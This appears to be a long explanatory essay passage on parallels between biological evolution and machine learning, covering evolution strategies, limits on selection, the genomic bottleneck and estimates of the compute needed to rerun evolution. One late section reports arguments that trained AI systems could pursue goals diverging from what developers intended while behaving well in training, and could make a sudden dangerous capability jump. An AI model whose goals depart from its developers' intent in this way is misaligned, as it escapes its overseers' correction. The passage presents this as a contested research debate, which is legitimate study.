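The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely small mutations. Whitelam and colleagues tested it with small finite mutations on two networks, with 90 and 7,489 weights, trained to reproduce a sine wave. Averaged over 1,000 mutation runs for the smaller network and 100 for the larger, each weight closely followed its path under gradient descent. The result applies to the simplest kind of evolutionary search, with no crossover and no competition between networks.

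Two procedures can move in the same direction on average and still need very different amounts of work to make progress, because their individual steps can include different amounts of random movement. In the version that accepts only improvements, the typical random movement per step in a network of *d* weights is σ√(*d*/2), while the average movement along the gradient is only about 0.4σ. The random part is about 150 times as long as the useful part with 7,489 weights, and would be about 56,000 times as long with a billion.

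### Standard optimizers from population genetics

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects that the acceptance rule in this proof comes from the physics of heat, and that no biologist should model evolution with it. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, starts from population genetics instead. Each organism's genotype is a list of numbers, offspring inherit it with small random changes, and fitness determines how many offspring there are. If the population forms a small bell-shaped cloud around an average genotype, then in one generation

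new average = old average + variance × slope of log fitness

new variance = old variance + mutation variance

The variance acts as the learning rate. Descending a loss is the same as climbing log fitness if log fitness equals minus the loss.

Mutation keeps widening the cloud until the approximation fails, so Grimmer follows a random slice of the population instead of all of it. A slice is narrower, and its centre is off by a random amount, which plays the part of *genetic drift*, the chance element in evolution. The size of this noise isn't a free choice:

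noise variance = mutation variance − (new variance − old variance)

If the mutation variance is 0.0001 and the modeller lowers the learning rate from 0.010 to 0.009, the noise variance must be 0.0011, which is the mutation variance plus the decrease in the learning rate. Because the noise variance can't be negative, the learning rate can't grow by more than the mutation variance in one generation.

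The slices can be long in some directions and thin in others, which gives the modeller a choice of preconditioner. Grimmer uses this choice to recover stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random samples of the data) and many approximations of Newton's method, provided they include the right noise. Some need a small change, because the shape of a slice can't depend on the slope at the place where it is about to land. Adam, a very widely used optimizer, needs a larger change because its momentum keeps it moving for a while even where the slope is zero, whereas evolution can move only by drift there. Grimmer replaces the momentum with extra variance in the direction of past progress, so that past success amplifies selection without substituting for it. The modified version still climbed a narrow curving ridge that plain noisy gradient ascent failed to climb.

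The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, mutations that are constant in size and random with respect to fitness, and fitness that doesn't depend on the rest of the population. It also assumes the population is clustered tightly enough that the fitness landscape curves little across it. Sexual species violate the first assumption, and interactions with predators, rivals and mates violate the one about fitness.

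Even where all the assumptions hold, the equivalence doesn't make the two processes equal. The slices are a way of accounting for the population, and Grimmer points out that a modeller could equally well follow single individuals, whose lineages would wander at random with no selection within them. Adding up all these lineages, weighted by fitness, would give the same total population. The faster simulations also calculate the slope using calculus, whereas in nature it had to come from births and deaths.

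### What it takes to find a slope

Engineers can measure a slope as nature does, by trying variants and comparing how well they do. In *evolution strategies* (ES), the experimenter perturbs all the weights at random many times, scores each result, and averages the perturbations weighted by their scores. Let θ be the current weights, *f* the fitness, and *v* a list of *d* random numbers with average zero and variance one. For a small step size σ,

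*f*(θ + σ*v*) ≈ *f*(θ) + σ(*g* · *v*)

where *g* is the list of true slopes and *g* · *v* is each slope times its perturbation, added up. Now multiply the score by *v* and average over many trials. The *f*(θ) part vanishes, because each entry of *v* is as often positive as negative. In the other part, each weight's perturbation multiplies its own slope by a square that averages one, and multiplies the other slopes by products that average zero. Only σ*g* is left. With *N* trials, the estimate is therefore

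*g* ≈ (1/(*N*σ)) × the sum of *f*(θ + σ*v*) × *v* over all trials

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula without assuming that *f* is smooth. In that case, the formula gives the slope of the fitness averaged over nearby weights, so ES can work on scores that jump abruptly and have no slopes to calculate.

Each trial returns only one number, which the formula must use to estimate the slope for all *d* weights. Suppose *f* is linear and the experimenter subtracts *f*(θ) from every score to reduce noise. Each trial then has the score *g* · *v* and contributes that score times the list *v*. The score's average square is the squared length of *g*, and each of the *d* entries in *v* has an average square of one. The contribution therefore has a squared length of about *d* times that of *g*, and almost all of it points in irrelevant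 directions. Averaging *N* independent trials divides the squared error by *N*, so the relative squared error is about *d*/*N*.

For a billion weights, this gives:

| Trials per step | Length of the error compared with the true gradient | Progress compared with an exact gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 times as long | about one millionth |
| 1 billion | equally long | about half |
| 100 billion | one tenth as long | about 99% |

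The last column assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction and that the experimenter uses the best step size for each level of noise. Using fewer trials per step allows only smaller steps, so it still takes about a billion trials in total to make as much progress as one exact step.

Backpropagation's single backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so computing all billion slopes takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes on the same training examples. This works because the network is a known formula, and calculus can trace each weight's contribution through it. Evolution had no such formula for how a slightly longer beak would affect the number of surviving chicks.

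If a model has a billion weights but its loss curves noticeably in only 1,000 directions and is nearly flat in the rest, most of the estimate's error falls in the flat directions, where it does little harm. The estimate is no more accurate, but 1,000 replaces *d* in the progress calculation, so 1,000 trials achieve about half the progress of an exact step. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi et al., 2023) proves a version of this for a related method that compares two scores at a time. Its bound on the slowdown depends on the effective number of curved directions instead of the number of weights.

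This makes ES better suited to adjusting a trained model, where a few directions may be enough, than to training one from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues needed large populations to train from scratch, and later head-to-head experiments have measured the difference. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that σ must shrink faster than 1/√*d* for the estimate to approach the true gradient as networks grow. A perturbation of *d* weights has a length of about σ√*d*, so with a billion weights, even a σ of 1/30,000 moves the network a distance of about one. If σ is too large, the trials test weights too far from the current ones to estimate the gradient there accurately.

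### How much selection can learn in a generation

Another measure of selection is how much information it adds to a genome. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive. Choosing one in eight takes three yes-or-no questions, so selection can supply at most 3 bits.

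The example illustrates an argument in R. P. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). Worden's limit applies to the whole species, not to each couple, so a larger population would not gain information faster. For any one part of an organism, Worden put the usual rate at a small fraction of a bit per generation. If this is right, a few hundred thousand generations could have added very little to the genetic design of the human mind.

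In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay models a genome as a string of bits and fitness as the number of bits in the right state. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains at most about one bit per generation without sex, and on the order of the square root of the genome's length with it.

The difference comes from how the population renews its variation. Random genomes of a million bits have 500,000 correct bits on average, with a standard deviation of 500. The fitter half averages about 400 more, or 0.8 standard deviations. Clones can make this first gain too, but they then depend on new mutations for variation, and most mutations are harmful once most of the genome is correct. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' bits, which spreads the population out again without lowering its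 average, so the next generation can gain hundreds more correct bits.

Worden replied that fitness in real organisms is never a simple sum of independent contributions, and that the old limit therefore stands. Shuffling does break up genes that work well only together. But Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't need fitness to be additive. They measure information by how far selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution from what mutation and chance would have produced. The gain per generation is at most

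*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size, *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures how unequal the population's fitness is. If the fitter half leaves all the offspring equally, *C* is one bit.

The older limits lack the factor *N*. Hledík and colleagues show that those limits describe very strong selection, such as when every individual without a new gene fails to breed. Selection that strong mostly makes the gene spread faster. Weak selection on many genes shifts each outcome slightly and needs much less inequality in fitness to do so, so it can accumulate up to *N* times as much information for the same total inequality. With an effective population of 10,000 and *C* at 0.03, the ceiling is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations.

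They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. So Worden's limit of a fraction of a bit does not hold in general, and the new ceiling is only an upper bound on how fast evolution actually went.

An engineer has to test every candidate, so the gain from a larger population requires more tests. Dividing the limit by *N* leaves *k* × *C* bits per individual. An asexual search that keeps the better half gets at most one bit per test, so fixing just one bit in each of a billion weights would take at least a billion tests. ES needs about as many trials for one good gradient step, for a similar reason, since a single score carries little information.

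### What selection can find

Speed limits don't show whether selection can reach a particular design. That depends heavily on partial credit. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, revisits Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 letter wheels, spun at random once a second. If only the complete phrase counts, finding it takes about 10^25 years on average. If each correct letter stays in place but the letters must come right in a fixed order, it takes about 10 minutes. If they can come right in any order, it takes about a minute and a half. The example assumes partial credit, but real organisms also have to survive every intermediate stage. Their problem is more like the harder puzzle of changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at each step. The path between two words may be long, or may not exist.

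The computer scientist Leslie Valiant framed this question mathematically in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism's fitness is how well its responses to its circumstances agree, on average, with the ideal ones. Each generation tests a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences and keeps one that does better, or at least no worse. Valiant calls a class of behaviours *evolvable* if this process gets close to the ideal from any starting point, using resources that grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

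Some simple behaviours fail this test. Suppose an organism receives 100 yes-or-no signals and should act only when an odd number of signals in a particular subset are on. If the signals are random, an organism that uses any other subset is right exactly half the time. Nearly correct subsets therefore have no advantage over other wrong ones, and there are 2^100 subsets to try. A learner that sees individual cases with their correct answers can treat them as equations and solve the problem after slightly more than 100 cases.

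Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) showed that such evolution can learn exactly what can be learned from *correlational statistical queries*, which give only rough estimates of how well a guess agrees with the right answer on average. If the mix of circumstances is fixed in advance, these queries are as powerful as queries that estimate the average of any quantity calculated from the circumstances and their right answers. If one mechanism must work for every mix, they are less powerful, and some rules as simple as a weighted vote can't evolve. Feldman's proofs that behaviours can evolve allow specially designed mutation schemes, so they don't show that real genomes can evolve those behaviours.

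Gradient training uses more information than a single score, but it shares part of this limit. The gradient of the loss is an average over training cases, and if those averages are noisy, gradient descent also fails on the odd-number problem.

Natural selection can take too long to reach even a local fitness peak, where no single mutation improves fitness. Artem Kaznatcheev proved this for some fitness landscapes in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), contrary to biologists' usual assumption that selection soon reaches such a peak. On some landscapes with a single peak, a short uphill path leads there from every genotype, but a population that takes one beneficial mutation at a time follows detours whose length grows exponentially with the number of genes. On some rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process of any kind can find even a local peak in a reasonable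 time, given a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory.

Using gradients doesn't avoid this problem. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that finding a point where gradient descent would stop, to very high precision, is probably intractable in the worst case, even with two variables. These results concern the hardest landscapes. A population can keep improving for a very long time without reaching a peak, and a trained network can be useful before gradient descent reaches a stopping point.

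### Unknown landscapes

Nobody knows how fitness depended on the genes that shaped nervous systems, which we would need to know to apply any of these theorems to the evolution of intelligence. Researchers can measure the effects of some mutations in a few environments, but they can't test the combinations available to extinct animals in environments that no longer exist. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2022) treats a standard model of selection and drift as a method for learning which genotype is fitter, and finds that selection is slower than a learner using Bayesian statistics. This comparison is possible because the fitness landscape is simple and the modellers know it.

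The missing facts could show that intelligence was easy or hard to evolve, and our existence is consistent with both. If improvements to early brains were mostly additive and depended on many genes of small effect, selection could have been fast, and an engineer copying it might need far fewer trials than the size of the genome suggests. If important abilities needed several changes that were useless separately, selection would have had little to act on, as with the organism with 100 signals.

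Even the value of *d* in *d*/*N* is uncertain for evolution, because nobody has counted the heritable directions that mattered. The number of connections in a brain is not the right count, because a genome doesn't store a brain's weights.

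## What in machine learning corresponds to the genome, the brain and a lifetime

Two processes produce an adult human mind. Evolution shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and growth and learning then shape a single brain within a lifetime. People who compare AI with biology disagree about which of these processes training resembles. The disagreement matters because some forecasts about AI rely on an analogy between training and human evolution.

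### Training as evolution

Training a network looks strange when compared with human learning. A language model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than a person with similar command of language ever sees. People can learn a new skill from an explanation or a few examples, but training a network to do the same by gradient descent takes a large dataset and a lot of computation, and may destroy a skill the network already had.

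In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that these contrasts come from comparing the wrong things. Evolution was slow too, drew on the experience of a vast number of ancestors, and could lose old abilities while adding new ones. In Buckman's mapping, the trained weights correspond to the genome, and a human lifetime corresponds to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the text it is processing, without changing its weights. In-context learning is fast, takes little compute and needs only a few examples, much like human learning.

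Buckman also gives reasons for doubt. The weights of a large language model hold more data than human DNA, and a model begins a conversation with far more knowledge than a newborn has. What a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the text, whereas people keep much of what they learn for decades.

### Training as lifetime learning

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, argues for a different mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to training. The engineers then take the place of natural selection, as the experimenter did in Turing's plan for a child machine.

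| In biology | Buckman's mapping | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers revising their designs |
| Genome | Trained weights | Code for the architecture and training |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Training |
| What an adult knows and does | The model's behaviour after reading its context | The trained model's behaviour |

For Byrnes, the evolution analogy combines three claims:

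- an automatic outer process, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner algorithm;
- the outer process does the real design work, so engineers don't know how the inner algorithm works;
- the inner algorithm is the complete AI and can think without the outer process, just as people can answer a question without waiting for natural selection.

Byrnes finds any two of these plausible together, but doesn't expect AGI to arrive in a way that satisfies all three. The main argument is that automatic search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand. For example, a computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, but nobody could write down all the details of shape and colour it uses to recognise a truck. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the algorithm rests on a few simple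 principles. Byrnes therefore expects people to keep inventing learning algorithms themselves, much as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds instead of evolving flying machines over many generations.

In-context learning complicates this argument, because gradient descent produced it without anyone designing it. Byrnes, writing when GPT-3 was the leading example, granted that such a model learns in a sense, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Byrnes thought AGI would probably need to keep running its learning algorithm while it works, as people do when what they learn in the first half of a hard problem changes how they think in the second. Language models have since become far more capable while their weights stay fixed during use, and they carry intermediate results forward as text. This weakens the prediction, but people did invent the transformer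 and its training procedure, as Byrnes's mapping implies.

### Training as a bit of both

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, took a middle position in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Engineers don't know how to run that process. Instead, they get a usable starting point from *pretraining*, which means training a network to imitate text from the internet. Karpathy called this "crappy evolution".

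Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the internal mechanisms for in-context learning and problem solving. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the mechanisms, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized knowledge.

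Patel also compared how much a model stores per token (a word or piece of a word) during training and when reading its context. The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. When it reads a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. By that analogy, a conversation is more like a few minutes of thought than a lifetime, because a lifetime also leaves long-term memories.

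The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that training a neural network does the work of both evolution and lifetime learning. He points out that most animal behaviour owes little to learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. A network that starts from random weights has no innate abilities, so its training has to extract the regularities that evolution found as well as those that an animal learns. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the standard term for training on labelled examples. For a network trained from scratch, the most accurate comparison seems to be with evolution and lifetime learning together, rather than with either alone.

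### The genomic bottleneck

The genome also differs from a set of trained weights in size. Human DNA has about 3 × 10^9 letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections (synapses) in all. To list one connection, the genome would have to pick out its target from 10^11 neurons, which takes about 37 bits. The full list would need

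10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it were devoted to wiring. Zador rounds the gap to six orders of magnitude and calls it the *genomic bottleneck*.

The genome of an animal with a very small brain has room to specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect to which would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

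A human genome has to specify rules for growing and adjusting a brain, and short rules can produce very large structures. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador's more ambitious example is "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible". That rule is also short, but it leaves almost all the work to learning. Repetition in the brain also seems to reduce how much the genome has to specify. The visual and auditory areas of the cortex have similar wiring, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex consists of copies of one basic circuit.

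*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to the compressed middle layer of an image-generating network, where a short list of numbers jointly determines a whole picture and no single number stands for an ear or a leg. Parts of the genome likewise mostly don't correspond to parts of the animal, so the paper rejects the familiar idea of the genome as a blueprint. The second half of the network decodes the list into an image. In an animal, the growing embryo does the decoding, and it has to build its own decoder as it develops from one cell.

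By size, then, the genome looks more like code than weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. The code that defines and trains such a model would easily fit in a genome. This favours Byrnes's mapping, although counting weights can exaggerate how much information a network needs if a short set of rules could generate most of the weights.

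### Networks grown from a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a network can be compressed into such wiring rules. A large network, standing for the brain, performs a task. A much smaller network, standing for the genome, takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running the small network on every pair sets all the connections in the large one. In each cycle, the researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then reset the large network's weights to the small one's approximation.

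The rewired networks could recognise images before any further training:

| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task. On a simple video game, networks compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the first episode.

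Shuvaev and colleagues also hoped that compression would keep the most general features and so help with new tasks, but the results were mixed. A network grown from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The photograph genome helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although it was 92 times smaller than those weights. On the photographs themselves, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster.

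These experiments show that a few thousand numbers can specify a network with hundreds of thousands of useful connections, but not that natural selection could find those numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks and copied learned weights back into the genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Their compression also falls well short of the 600,000-fold compression a human brain would need. However, they calculate that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger networks may compress further.

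A June 2026 experiment found that compression can also make a network's connections more robust. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) gave networks a stream of ones and zeros and asked whether the last *n* digits contained an odd number of ones, for every *n* from 2 to 40. Each network was a chain of identical modules, with one module added each time *n* increased. With 80 neurons per module, each link in the chain has 6,400 weights, so the links in a network that can handle *n* = 40 have about 243,000 in total. A small generating network produced all of these weights from a few thousand numbers. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links withstood random disturbance better than links trained directly.

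The generated links were close to copies of one another, which suits a task that repeats the same operation at every step. But the advantages also appeared on a second memory task, which involves comparing digits from different points in the stream. Some of the generating networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random initial weights. The experiment supports the idea that compact rules can wire a capable network, but Hamidi and colleagues designed the chain of modules themselves and trained the generating network by backpropagation.

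### How learning can make evolution faster

If the genome leaves much of the brain's wiring to learning, a genome's fitness depends on what the brain becomes after it has learned. This can make an otherwise impossible search feasible. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of connections is useful. A combination that gets 19 of the 20 right is as useless as any other wrong one, so selection has no partial successes to favor.

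In their model, each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 means the connection is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a question mark means it is a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism learns only by trying random settings of these switches, and it stops if it finds the good combination.

Suppose that there are 1,000 organisms in each generation, each with time for 1,000 guesses. Half of all genes are question marks, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. An organism can succeed only if none of its genes is wrong, and the chance of that is

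0.75^20 ≈ 0.3%

About three organisms per generation meet this condition. Most of them have too many open switches to succeed, but on average one organism finds the good combination every two generations. If every gene were a random 1 or 0, with nothing left to learning, an organism would succeed only about once every thousand generations.

Learning also lets selection favor organisms that have only some of the correct genes. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open switches has 1,024 settings to try, so it has about a 62% chance of success in 1,000 guesses. One with fifteen correct genes and five open switches has only 32 settings to try and will usually succeed early in life. Each additional correct gene therefore improves an organism's chances, and the fitness landscape, which without learning is flat with a single spike, becomes a hill. In a later commentary on the simulation,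 Conor Houghton describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

Hinton and Nowlan's learners found the good combination after far fewer than a million organisms, while the same search without learning never found it. Even a lucky non-learner would have struggled to pass the combination on, because mating with an ordinary partner would break it up. A learner's offspring can inherit most of the right genes and learn the rest. What an organism learns does not enter its genes, but selection gradually replaces question marks with correct genes, which biologists call the *Baldwin effect*. The last few question marks tend to stay, because an organism can learn a few switch settings so quickly that fixing them in the genes brings little advantage.

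Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem, and they didn't claim that real genes control single connections. The effect is important only if the fitness landscape would otherwise have no useful slope, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are. The organism also has to recognise the good combination when it finds it, and that ability must have evolved first.

The simulation suggests a reason for engineers to combine a search over designs with training. An architecture that is only roughly right can still score well once gradient descent has set its weights, so the designer can recognize partial success. Anyone rerunning evolution on a computer could get the same benefit by letting the organisms learn. Evolution looks so difficult because some important changes are useless unless they occur together, and learning might make those combinations much easier to find.

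### Would AI capabilities jump as human capabilities did?

Human capabilities grew slowly for a very long time and then very quickly, while brains hardly changed. In 2022 Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, predicted that AI could make a similar jump, which he called the sharp left turn. At some point, a system would generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology to a dangerous level, probably without specific training in the tasks it did best. Soares noted that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for better rocket engineers. Byrnes quotes this argument at length in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

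The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the parallel in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He attributes the human jump to a peculiar waste in evolution, in which nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived from each generation to the next, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

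AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. Gradient descent changes the model directly and the changes persist, and developers put most of their computation into one large run instead of millions of short-lived learners. They usually train a new model from scratch, but it uses several times the computation of the last one, so reusing the earlier work would save only a modest share. Pope still thinks fast progress is possible if AI speeds up AI research or collects its own new training data, but he expects a less abrupt change than the one culture caused.

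Buckman's mapping may leave a gap in this argument. If a conversation corresponds to a lifetime, language models do lose most of what they work out, and a reliable way to keep it might give them some of the benefit that culture gave people. The gain could be large without approaching Pope's billion, because developers don't use anything like a billion times more computation to run a model than to train it.

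Byrnes has a different objection, which is that Pope's account covers only the sharing of ideas, which language models already do well. Cultural progress also needs people to generate ideas, select the good ones, and build on them indefinitely. A group of mathematicians shut in a building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense and build on them. Byrnes thought that the public models of January 2025 did not have this full combination to any significant degree, and that an AI that acquired it could move far beyond existing knowledge without new training data from people.

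Byrnes's claim that AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself is now out of date. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 (The Decoder, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026). Models can now generate and select ideas well enough to make discoveries in mathematics, but a single proof doesn't show whether they can keep building on their own discoveries.

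Pope's history is also disputable. Many animals pass on some of what they learn through imitation or parental teaching, so an inability to pass on learning may not be what held them back. The first cultures could have depended on some rarer event, such as the appearance of a particular kind of language. If so, nobody understands the human jump well enough to say that its cause is absent from AI development. But the jump isn't good evidence for Soares's prediction either, because its cause may be as irrelevant to AI as the one Pope describes.

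### Would AI goals diverge from the training target?

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky also argue that evolution didn't make our ancestors want what it selected for. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is an individual's success in passing on copies of its genes, including copies carried by relatives. Our ancestors wanted food, sex and company, which led to fitness in the conditions of the time. When people became clever enough to change those conditions, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

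Yudkowsky also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on genes. Training tends to correct an agent's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal if the agent still behaves perfectly in every training case. Greater intelligence could therefore make an AI's beliefs more accurate in unfamiliar situations without bringing its goals any closer to what its developers intended.

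Pope thinks the human example is the wrong kind of evidence. It would be relevant if a person had learned in the ancestral environment and then behaved differently in a modern city, but nobody has done this. Modern people grow up in modern surroundings, so their brains learn from different experiences and rewards than their ancestors' brains did. In machine learning terms, ancient and modern humans are two training runs on different data. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better guide to how training shapes an AI's values.

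A related reply compares training to selective breeding. Developers choose the training data and decide what to reward, as breeders choose which animals to mate and what conditions to keep them in. Dogs descend from wolves, and people have had considerable success in breeding many of them to be good companions. Gradient descent should be a better tool than breeding, because it adjusts every weight directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation. It can also give a model a detailed concept of what people want, whereas the human genome contains no concept of inclusive fitness that evolution could have tied our desires to.

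Breeding shows that selection can produce reliably friendly animals if someone chooses the target carefully. It is weaker evidence about agents more capable than their breeders, since a dog that is good company in a household might have very different effects if it could run the world. An agent that has a concept of human welfare also won't necessarily want it. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a model can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk, and they think it can predict the words of kind people without becoming kind.

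In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also use the genomic bottleneck to argue against expecting human-like values from training. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A small genome couldn't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people care about their friends were a simple solution. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate patterns of behaviour, so it needs the simple solution less. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doubt that raising AI systems in a simulated tribe would give them human values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is more open to learning from our evolutionary past. One of the proposals it assesses is a training curriculum that retraces that past to build in safe behaviour.

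One of Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments offers a little support for the claim about bottlenecks. They rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward, and ordinary training often taught it to slide along on its back or tumble on its head. With a network grown from a compressed genome, it ran normally, as the researchers had wanted, and adapted faster when they increased gravity by half. This evidence is limited because the compression was only about fivefold and a running style is very different from a value such as honesty.

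## What it would cost to rerun evolution on computers

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires a computer that can repeat the selection that produced human beings. People who discuss how much computation this would take mostly rely on two estimates, both of which count the computation that animal brains performed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a rate, the FLOP/s a computer would need to rerun the evolution of brains in one year. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated a total in FLOP, regardless of how long the computer takes. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so anyone who compares the first estimate's rate directly with the second's total will be wrong by more than seven orders of magnitude.

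### Shulman and Bostrom's rate

Testing the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. To test how intelligent an animal is, a computer may have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. They start with 10^19 insects alive at any time and give each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This is deliberately high. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 insect neurons, and another factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest brings the total to 10^25. Humans account for less than a ten-millionth of this, since before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with under 10^11 neurons each.

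The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real nerve cell, takes 1.2 million, and a model that also divides the cell into many compartments takes three or four orders of magnitude more than that. In the other direction, a model that treats groups of neurons together could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple one. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life, so

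required rate = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed to finish in a year | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

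Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, because the same inputs give about 10^34. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get only a thousandth of an operation per second.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s. That would just match the bottom of the range they printed, but it is only a thousandth of the corrected figure.

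### Cotra's total

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI if engineers' methods were only about as efficient as natural selection. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to when animals split from other forms of life, about 600 million years ago, and rounded the time since then to 10^16 seconds.

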